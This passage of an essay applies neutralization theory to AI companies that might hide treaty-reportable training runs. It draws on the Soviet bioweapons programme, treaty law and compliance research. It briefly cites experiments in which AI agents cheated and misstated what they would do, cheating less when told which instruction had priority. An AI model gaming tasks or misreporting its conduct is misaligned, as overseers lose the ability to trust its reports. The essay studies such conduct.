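Some of the visitors had a strong reason not to be convinced. Alibek told Frontline that a general had threatened to dismiss subordinates who came back without evidence of an American programme. When the delegation's report contained none, General Kalinin, who was Alibek's superior, and a colleague attached a summary claiming that the visit had proved the programme existed. Alibek resigned, and came to think that the most senior officials had always known there was no programme and had kept claiming there was one "to instill in us a sense of urgency".

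### How far the Soviet case supports the theory

Alibek published his memoir for American readers, seven years after he left Russia. A man who helped prepare weapons that could have killed millions would probably rather remember that he was deceived. Even by his own account, his belief about America was only one reason he kept working, as he also enjoyed the research, rose quickly and earned as much as a government minister. He had lobbied to close the programme before the trip, when he still suspected the Americans, so losing that belief can't be the whole reason he turned against it.

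Others dispute some of Alibek's facts. He describes a 1988 meeting about loading anthrax onto SS-18 missiles, and says that Soviet scientists had already adapted older intercontinental missiles to carry germs. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for such a missile. A British inspector told the reviewer in The New York Review of Books that one plant could not have made two tons of dried anthrax a day, only two tons of spores in water. These disputes are a reason not to rely on Alibek's details, though they don't concern what he believed about America.

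His view of what the leaders knew is a guess. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to learn about top-level decisions, and that the documents are still secret.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published a long history of the programme in 2012. It drew on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers and declassified Western documents, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. They found that American agencies had encouraged the false belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed misleading information to Soviet intelligence, and after 1969 they used a double agent to claim that a secret American weapons programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended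 by the middle of that year.

The effect of the deception is less clear. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the two historians as writing that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since a false belief may have enlarged one part of a programme that the leaders would have kept anyway. They had other motives. The programme dated from 1928, when by Leitenberg's account no other country had one. Zilinskas adds that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and that scientists used the military to bring genetic engineering into the country.

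So the belief that America was cheating probably helped some of the scientists live with their work. There is much less evidence that this belief led their government to break the treaty.

### What a race could excuse in an AI company

Suppose a treaty, applied to companies through national law, now requires the AI team from the earlier examples to report every training run above a certain size. The team's rivals are in another country that has also signed the treaty. The team lets a run grow past the limit and doesn't report it. Its members can use most of the same excuses as before, but the race makes those excuses sound more important.

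| What someone on the team says | The excuse it resembles | What would have to be true | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They are cheating too" | Everybody does it | Rivals really are hiding runs, and the team has evidence | Why the team hasn't told its government |
| "We are the careful ones" | Appeal to higher loyalties, or the replacement argument | A rival would build the model just as soon and do more harm with it | Why careful people would avoid an inspection |
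| "The rule was written for slower times" | Negating the norm | The limit no longer picks out the dangerous runs | Why nobody asked for a new limit |
| "One run harms nobody" | Denial of injury | The run is safe, and nobody relies on the reports being complete | How anyone outside could know that |

None of the four claims explains why a race would justify not reporting the run. The treaty in this example doesn't forbid the run, so the team could have trained its model and sent the report. A race is a reason to train quickly, but it is a reason not to report only if reporting would put the company at a disadvantage, for example if the office froze the run for two weeks or let the details reach a rival. The team would then have to show that this was likely and would have mattered.

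The excuse "They are cheating too" is especially hard to disprove. Alibek at first took rusty doors as a sign of clever concealment, and an engineer can take a rival's clean inspection as a sign of concealment too. It helps to ask him what he would expect to see if the rival were keeping the treaty. If he can't think of anything, his belief isn't based on evidence about the rival.

Both sides can also sincerely say that they are more careful than the other, and at least one of them is wrong. A company knows how seriously its own staff take safety but sees only its rival's products, so it is likely to judge itself the more careful. The complaint that a rule is out of date is often fair. Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a limit on the amount of computing then misses some of the models it was meant to catch, but this is a reason to lower the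 limit rather than ignore it.

Even a harmless hidden run could still damage the treaty. If the other country finds out, its engineers can truthfully say "they are cheating too", which gives the next team a better excuse for hiding a run than the first team had.

### How the excuse depends on the job

Nobody seems to have studied people at AI companies in this position, so we can only guess from how excuses vary elsewhere. Benson found that people's excuses depend on their offence, and they probably depend on their job too.

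An engineer has no way to check whether a foreign laboratory is hiding training runs. His managers and politicians tell him that it is, and like Alibek's colleagues, he may sincerely believe this even if it is false. He can also use the race to deny responsibility, by saying that his superiors have seen intelligence he hasn't.

His chief executive can find out more easily, because she can pay for research on competitors and ask officials what they know. She is also the person most likely to describe the breach as a service to her country, her investors or a public that would be worse off if a careless rival won. Even if she suspects that the claim about rivals is false, she can repeat it to her staff, as Alibek thought the Soviet leaders had done.

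The race is least useful as an excuse for the compliance officer. Her job is to send the report, she knows the rule better than anyone else in the organization, and a foreign rival's actions don't change what she has to report. She probably needs an excuse about the rule or her own authority. She could decide that an extended run isn't a new run, or that the matter is now one of national security and no longer hers to decide. She might also delay the report until after the release.

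A breach may need all three to go along with it. If each had a separate excuse and a 50% chance of accepting it, the chance of all three accepting would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if they all rely on the same belief about the race, they will tend to accept or refuse together, and the chance could be close to 50%.

### When an excuse changes the decision

An excuse can matter even if the company also faces inspections and fines. Suppose the executive values hiding the run at 100. She thinks inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it, and the penalty would be 300, so the expected penalty is 60. She also accepts the rule, and breaking it would trouble her as much as losing another 60. Hiding the run is then worth 100 − 60 − 60 = −20 to her, so she reports it.

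Now suppose she comes to believe that the race excuses the breach, and this halves the moral cost to 30. Hiding the run is now worth 100 − 60 − 30 = 10, so she hides it, even though the gain, the penalty and the inspectors are the same as before.

Better inspections could make up for this. If *G* is the gain, *M* the moral cost and *F* the penalty, a breach is no longer worthwhile for her once the chance of detection is higher than (*G* − *M*)/*F*. Without the excuse, that threshold is 40/300, or about 13%, so a 20% chance is enough to deter her. With the excuse, it is 70/300, or about 23%. If she felt no moral cost at all, inspectors would need to catch more than a third of hidden runs.

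The excuse cut the executive's moral cost by 30. With a penalty of 300, that raised the chance of detection needed to deter him or her by ten percentage points. If the penalty were 3,000, the same excuse would raise it by only one point, so excuses matter most where penalties are light. A company that breaks the White House accord pays no fine, so apart from damage to its reputation, only the moral cost counts against the gain. Someone whose moral cost was 60 wouldn't break the accord for a gain of 50, but would if an excuse cut that cost to 30. Excuses matter little when the gain is very large. If hiding the run were worth 1,000, the executive would do it with or without an excuse.

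Belief in a race can also change the other numbers.

| What the executive believes | Gain | Expected penalty | Moral cost | Value of hiding the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special about a race | 100 | 60 | 60 | −20 |
| The race excuses the breach | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| The race makes the model more valuable | 130 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Her government would halve the penalty for a company it needs to win | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 |

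She hides the run in each of the last three rows, and she might later give the same explanation each time ("we couldn't risk losing"). But the race works as an excuse only in the second row. In the third she hides the run because she wants the model more, and in the fourth because she is less afraid of punishment. In those two cases, she would still hide it if an investigator took away her excuse.

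The figures are invented, and nobody has measured how guilty an AI executive would feel about breaking a treaty. Some people, like a minority in the mouse experiment, apparently don't weigh a rule in this way. And if the sceptics about neutralization are right, the excuse reduces guilt only after the first breach, so it would make the second hidden run more likely but not the first.

### Whether an agreement would weaken the excuse itself

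The example takes the executive's belief about her rivals as given, but a credible agreement might change that belief. In the hospital example, each company kept its pledge as long as it thought the other was less than 70% likely to break it. If inspectors visit a rival's data centres and find nothing hidden, an executive who had put the chance of cheating at 90% has reason to lower her estimate, perhaps far enough to keep the treaty herself. People who doubt that an AI treaty could survive a race often assume that the treaty wouldn't change what everyone expects their rivals to do.

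The 1972 convention is a poor test of this because it had no inspections, though the two sides did eventually exchange visits. Americans and Britons who went to Soviet sites in January 1991 found clear evidence of a weapons programme. The Soviets who visited America that December found none. Some of them changed their minds, while others kept looking and climbed water towers in their search. Inspections can therefore remove a false suspicion from people who are willing to give it up, but they can also show that a suspicion was right.

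After the director of a Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain in October 1989, the two Western governments could truthfully say that the other side was cheating. Leitenberg recounts that they protested formally in March 1990, and that their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Neither government is known to have started a secret programme in response. So even a correct belief that a rival is cheating doesn't have to lead to a breach.

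They gave up fairly little by holding back, though. According to Alibek and Handelman, Nixon's advisers had told him that biological warfare was impractical. A government that thought advanced AI would decide who dominates the next century might find it much harder to go on protesting. The protests also worked slowly. Gorbachev kept denying that the programme existed, President Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992, and as of 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

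### What the law allows when another party really cheats

A state doesn't have to keep a treaty forever while another state breaks it. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers a "material breach", in which a state repudiates the treaty without a legal ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Secretly training models far above an agreed limit would very likely qualify, but filing one form late probably wouldn't.

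If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other can use the breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. If there are more parties, the others can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree, and a state that the breach has especially affected can suspend it towards the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one breach "radically changes the position of every party". That clause suits arms control, since a state that disarms is in danger if even one other state secretly doesn't, and it might suit an AI treaty for the same reason.

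A state that uses these rights has to do so openly. Under Article 65 of the same convention, it notifies the other parties in writing, gives its reasons and normally waits at least three months. If another party objects, the states involved have to look for a peaceful settlement. Many treaties add their own procedures. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, or leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Soviet leaders who sincerely thought that America was cheating could have done either, but they remained members and hid their biological weapons programme.

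Expecting the other side to break a treaty is also not enough to justify ending it. In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was ending a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube, partly because Czechoslovakia was building works to divert the river. The International Court of Justice decided in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the water in October 1992. A government that excused breaking an AI agreement by saying its rival was about to cheat would have the same problem.

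These rights belong to states because states are the parties to a treaty. A company has to obey the national law that applies the treaty until a legislature changes that law or a court sets it aside, whatever a foreign rival has done. The company can give its evidence to the government, publish it, and ask the government to suspend the treaty, but it still has to report its runs.

There is also a practical reason for this. A company that decides for itself whether a rival has cheated stands to profit from deciding that it has. Governments can be just as biased, as the report on the American visit showed, but a government that invokes Article 60 has to state its case to other governments, which can dispute it. A company that retaliates in secret may also put its own country in breach of the agreement. The other side would then have a real violation to complain about, even if its own companies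 had done nothing wrong.

A company's contract with its own government still binds it when a rival outside the contract cheats, unless the contract says otherwise. A company can publicly withdraw from a voluntary pledge such as the White House accord. An executive who is sure that a rival is hiding training runs has strong reason to say so publicly, because exposure would hurt the rival. If she instead keeps quiet and doesn't file her own report, she may be protecting a source, or she may be less sure about the rival than she tells her staff.

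## What reduces the use of excuses

The executive in the last example stopped reporting her training run once she came to believe that the race excused hiding it. More inspectors or a larger fine could deter her again. Her government could also try to take away the excuse, so that hiding the run would trouble her as much as before. Shops have tried something similar with shoplifters, traffic authorities with speeding drivers, and researchers with employees who ignore security rules.

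### Removing excuses at the moment of choice

Situational crime prevention means changing the situations in which people offend rather than their characters. It mostly relies on locks, cameras and other measures that make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. In 1997 the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Ross Homel added the aim of removing excuses. They were thinking of offences that ordinary people commit, such as drink-driving, cheating on taxes and stealing from an employer. Most people have many chances to commit these offences and face little condemnation if they do.

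One method is to state the rule where people decide whether to follow it. A sign that reads "Shoplifting is stealing" is most useful in a shop, where a customer may be thinking that the store can afford the loss. On a school noticeboard, it could at best change pupils' general attitudes. Another method is to make the rule easy to follow. If a library checks out books quickly, nobody can excuse taking one without checking it out by saying that the queue was too long. Authorities can also make the offence or its harm more visible. Roadside displays show drivers how fast they are going, and a shop could tell customers what thefts cost its staff last year, to counter the excuse that insurance covers everything.

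The psychologist Richard Wortley thought that situations can give people a new reason to offend as well as an opportunity. According to *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003), he drew on Sykes and Matza to describe how a situation can weaken someone's moral objections by making the rule seem less legitimate, the person less accountable, the harm smaller or the victim less deserving of concern. Each of these suggests a different remedy. For example, a sign about the rule won't help much if a customer accepts the rule but thinks that breaking it harms nobody.

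Cornish and Clarke were more cautious. They distinguished "predatory" offenders, who have few scruples and are ready to offend, from "mundane" offenders, whose scruples may stop them if the situation offers no excuse. Removing excuses should work mainly on mundane offenders and beginners. Most of the engineers in the AI team are probably closer to the mundane type, since they argued for the reporting rule themselves. An executive who would hide a run even without an excuse, because she would gain so much from it, is closer to the predatory type, and a reminder is unlikely to stop her.

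Cornish and Clarke also doubted that brief exposure to a cue has much effect on people who aren't already inclined to offend. They thought such influences were strongest where people can't get away from them for long periods, as in a prison. An office is much easier to leave, but employees hear the same remarks from the same colleagues for years. An engineer who hears every week that rivals are cheating may need more than one training session to stop believing it.

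If thefts fall after a shop puts up a sign, the sign may have removed an excuse, or it may have warned thieves that the staff are watching. Cornish and Clarke accepted that it can be hard to tell which explanation is right, because different offenders can take different information from the same sign. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the sign somewhere with no staff to watch.

### Messages that answer an excuse in advance

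Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Even Think About It!*, tested three kinds of statement that a company might include in security training. The first explained why a security policy matters. The second said that other employees would not violate it. The third countered an excuse in advance, as in this invented example: "A tight deadline is not a reason to skip this step." Full-time working adults read one, two or all three kinds, then read a story about a possible violation and said whether they would comply. The researchers varied the combinations, which let them estimate the effect of each kind separately.

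Answering the excuse strongly reduced people's stated intention to break the policy. Explaining the policy reduced it only weakly, and saying that others complied had no effect. In the stories where the researchers explicitly suggested an excuse, only the message that answered excuses worked.

This is better evidence than a correlation between excuses and intentions, because the researchers chose which messages people read. But they measured only what people said they would do, and what the AI agents said they would do was a poor guide to what they did. People who have just read that a deadline is no excuse can also easily guess which answer the researchers want. Real employees might face the deadline months after taking a course.

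The same researchers had run a similar experiment on password rules in 2013. They tested messages that countered three excuses: that nobody gets hurt, that good work earns someone the right to break a rule, and that breaking the rule is necessary. These messages reduced the intention to break the rules about as much as messages about punishment did, whether the wording was positive or negative. So a company that already threatens punishment can't assume that countering excuses will work better. But the signatories of the White House accord face no fines, so a message that works as well as a threat would be useful there.

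The message about other employees had no effect, which is surprising because AI agents cheated less after a teammate said it had reported a problem honestly. The results may differ because the teammate described what it had done with the same kind of problem, while Barlow's message made a general claim about colleagues. An employee who has seen passwords on sticky notes has reason to doubt such a claim. People and language models may also respond differently.

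### Honesty reminders that failed

A cheaper idea is to remind people to be honest just before they have a chance to lie. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues published an article with three studies that seemed to show that people lie less if they sign an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. According to BuzzFeed News, at least one insurance company adopted the method, government agencies around the world tested it, and other researchers cited the article more than 400 times.

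Data Colada, a blog that investigates problems in behavioural research, recounts that the five original authors and two others failed to replicate the effect in six studies published in 2020. A group of scientists then found that the 2012 article relied on faked data, and the journal retracted it in September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al*, 2021). One of the original authors, Dan Ariely, also co-wrote the research on continuous cheating discussed earlier, which used different data.

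In a note on Many Co-Authors' *Living #24*, a web page about who collected the data, six of the 2020 article's authors say that they told the journal about some reporting errors and asked for a correction. They add that the last of the article's six studies, a close replication of one of the originals, took place at three locations but left out the original's control condition. These are flaws in the article, but they don't restore the evidence for the original effect.

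An older reminder also failed when researchers retested it. In a 2008 experiment, when people had a chance to cheat on a set of number puzzles, those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled ten books from school, which suggested that they cheated less. In 2018, researchers reported that 25 laboratories had repeated the experiment. In the main analysis, which used 19 of the laboratories and 4,674 participants, people who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles, a difference small enough to be chance.

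According to neutralization theory, one reason such reminders might fail is that a person who thinks his case is an exception can sign an honesty statement sincerely. If our engineer believes that an extended run isn't a new run, she can sign "this report is complete" at the top or the bottom of the form without feeling uneasy. A question such as "Did any run continue past its planned end date, and how much computing did it use in total?" would be harder for her because she would have to give the figure or write something she knows is false.

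But an explanation like this is easy to come up with after an experiment has failed. Many researchers and officials had found the signature effect believable, and the experiments by Barlow and colleagues have not shown that answering an excuse changes conduct. A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving half of its teams the specific question and the other half the general declaration, then comparing both sets of forms with the computer logs.

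### Writing an agreement that leaves less room

The contract in the running example could have settled several points in advance, such as whether an extension counts towards the limit. But people also exploit exceptions, which a drafter can't always avoid. If the contract allows a company to delay a report "where security requires it", the security staff can nearly always say that it does. A narrower clause could let the company leave out the technical details of an unrepaired flaw for 30 days, as long as it reports the run on time and says that it has left something out. People with a real security problem would then have no need to break the rule, and other people would find it harder to use security as an excuse.

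The drafter can also state which duty comes first when two conflict. The security staff want to keep the model secret and the compliance officer has to report it, so each can claim the contract gave them no choice. The drafter could add a sentence giving priority to the duty to report. The best evidence for this comes from the AI agents, none of which cheated once they were told which instruction had priority and that they could report the conflict. Employees may be harder to persuade, because whoever files the report may have to explain to their boss why the release is late.

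Precise wording can give people new excuses. If the contract lists five kinds of run that it covers, an engineer may decide that his is a sixth kind, which it doesn't cover. A drafter can reduce this problem by stating the purpose of the rule and requiring people to report doubtful cases.

The opposite mistake is to make the rule so strict that people stop respecting it. Suppose the drafter, worried about loopholes, lowers the limit until the team has to report 200 runs a year, although the office studies only three of the reports. An engineer who says that a missing report would harm nobody would usually be right, and he might then stop taking the rule seriously for the three that matter. In Siponen and Vance's survey, people who excused violations of restrictive policies were more willing to break the rules.

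Some complaints about a rule are correct, so a company that treats every complaint as an excuse will keep bad rules longer than necessary. The office could publish a date each year for reviewing the limit and answer any company that proposes a change. Engineers who think the rule was written for slower times would then have somewhere to say so, and they would find it harder to justify ignoring the rule in the meantime.

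### Making "everyone cheats" a claim that people can check

People who break an agreement because they think rivals are breaking it should be able to tell someone who can investigate. The agreement could give companies a confidential channel to their own government, with a deadline for a reply. The government could then ask for an inspection or use legal remedies that a company doesn't have. There is little direct evidence that such a channel would help, though some of the AI agents used their chat to report the faulty test when they knew an auditor would read it.

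If companies had a channel for reporting competitors to the government, an executive who used the excuse "they are cheating too" could be asked whether she had reported it. But if the government never replies to reports, she gains a better excuse than before, because she can say that she warned the authorities and they did nothing. Companies might also make false accusations to burden a competitor with inspections. Requiring them to say what they saw and how they know would discourage some of this, though a company may have to protect a source.

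Publishing inspection results could also weaken the same excuse, by an amount that depends on how good the inspections are. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 90% chance that her rival hides training runs. The table shows how likely she should think this is after inspectors find nothing, if they never raise a false alarm and each inspection has the same independent chance of finding a hidden run.

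| Chance that one inspection finds a hidden run | After one clean inspection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| 50% | 82% | 69% | 53% |
| 90% | 47% | 8% | 1% |

If inspections find half of all hidden runs, two clean results would lower the executive's estimate to just below 70%, the level at which the companies in the hospital example started to keep their pledge. If inspections find only a tenth, she would need thirteen clean results. So suspicious people would be right not to change their minds when a government publishes the results of weak inspections, and the government shouldn't expect them to.

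The calculation also assumes that a second inspection has a new chance of finding what the first one missed. If the rival trains its models in a building that inspectors never visit, repeated inspections elsewhere prove little. Inspectors should therefore publish what they looked at as well as what they found. Some people, like the Soviet officer who climbed the water tower, still won't be convinced.

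In Barlow's experiment, telling employees that others complied had no effect, which is another reason for caution. Verified records might be more convincing than a bare statement, but nobody seems to have tested this with competing companies. The records could also show that many companies cheat. An honest government would have to publish that too, and the excuse that "everybody does it" would then be partly true. Including what happened to the violators in the same report would help.

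### What a company can do before a departure becomes routine

When an engineer extends a run, the scheduling software could warn her that the extension takes the run over the limit and that a report is due on Friday. It could also open the form with the figures already filled in and name the person responsible for sending it. She could then no longer say that she hadn't noticed, that filing was someone else's job or that the form took too long. This applies the situational approach to software. It could fail because people who see the same warning forty times a month learn to close it without reading.

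The message could show the harm of a missing report by mentioning what the office did with an earlier one, such as warning hospitals about a weakness. That would answer the excuse that a missing form hurts nobody. But the example must be true, so if the office has never used a report, that should change first.

A company can also record small departures from the rules, such as a report that arrived two days late, and review them every month, which could stop normalization early. The company would also reach people soon after a first violation, which matters if the sceptics are right that people settle on their excuses afterwards. For postponement, it may be enough to list overdue reports with their ages and the dates already promised, because it is harder to say "We'll send it next quarter" a third time when the first two dates are on the page.

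Records and reviews are not enough on their own. NASA had both before the *Challenger* launch, and its reviewers still accepted a little more damage each time. Reviewers can make the same mistake if they compare each departure with the previous one. If they approve any run up to 10% larger than the last one they approved, seven approvals could take the team to about 1.95 times the original limit (1.1⁷) without anyone approving a large increase. Reviewers should compare each run with the original limit, and at least one of them should come from outside the team.

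The company also has to decide how to treat people who admit breaking a rule. Employees will hide late reports if it punishes every one, but they may conclude that they can ignore the deadline if there are never any consequences. One compromise is to excuse a late report if the employee sends it within a week and explains the cause, but investigate if the same cause recurs. The explanations would also show the company which excuses its staff use.

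Training should start from those. A course on all twelve of Kaptein and van Helvoort's techniques would teach nine more excuses to an engineer who knew three, and the list might help people who want to break rules. In Barlow's experiment, the other two kinds of message had no effect when the story suggested an excuse, so it seems unwise to mention an excuse without answering it at once. Trainers could instead take two or three excuses that people in the department have used. For each one, they could explain why it fails, or admit that it is partly right and say whom to ask for a change to the rule.

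### What an inspector can ask

Inspectors usually check logs, equipment and forms, but they could also ask staff what they believe rivals are doing. The evidence from the vaccine markets suggests that such beliefs can affect what people do as well as how they explain it. A laboratory where most engineers think every competitor hides training runs may need more frequent inspections, even if its own records are clean.

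The inspector should ask before anyone has a breach to explain. "How likely is it that your main competitor reported all of its large runs last year?" is better than "Do your competitors cheat?", which suggests an answer. She should then ask what would change the person's mind and how he knows, because it matters whether he heard it from a former employee of the rival, his own chief executive or the news.

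The inspector should talk to the engineer, the chief executive and the compliance officer separately. If all three describe the same rival's hidden data centre in nearly the same words, they may have good information, or one of them may have told the others. She can pass a specific claim to people who can check it. If it is false, she can tell the staff, which might remove the excuse before anyone uses it.

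Nobody seems to have tested such interviews on AI companies, and they could easily fail. A company's lawyers may coach its staff to say they have no opinion about competitors. Employees may also fear that an honest answer will count against them. It shouldn't, since many people who believe that others cheat don't cheat themselves, and employees will stop mentioning the belief if an inspector treats it as a sign of guilt. The inspector could keep individual answers confidential and report only how many people at each laboratory gave each answer. Even those counts might identify someone in a compliance department of three people, so she would have to combine their answers with those of a larger group.
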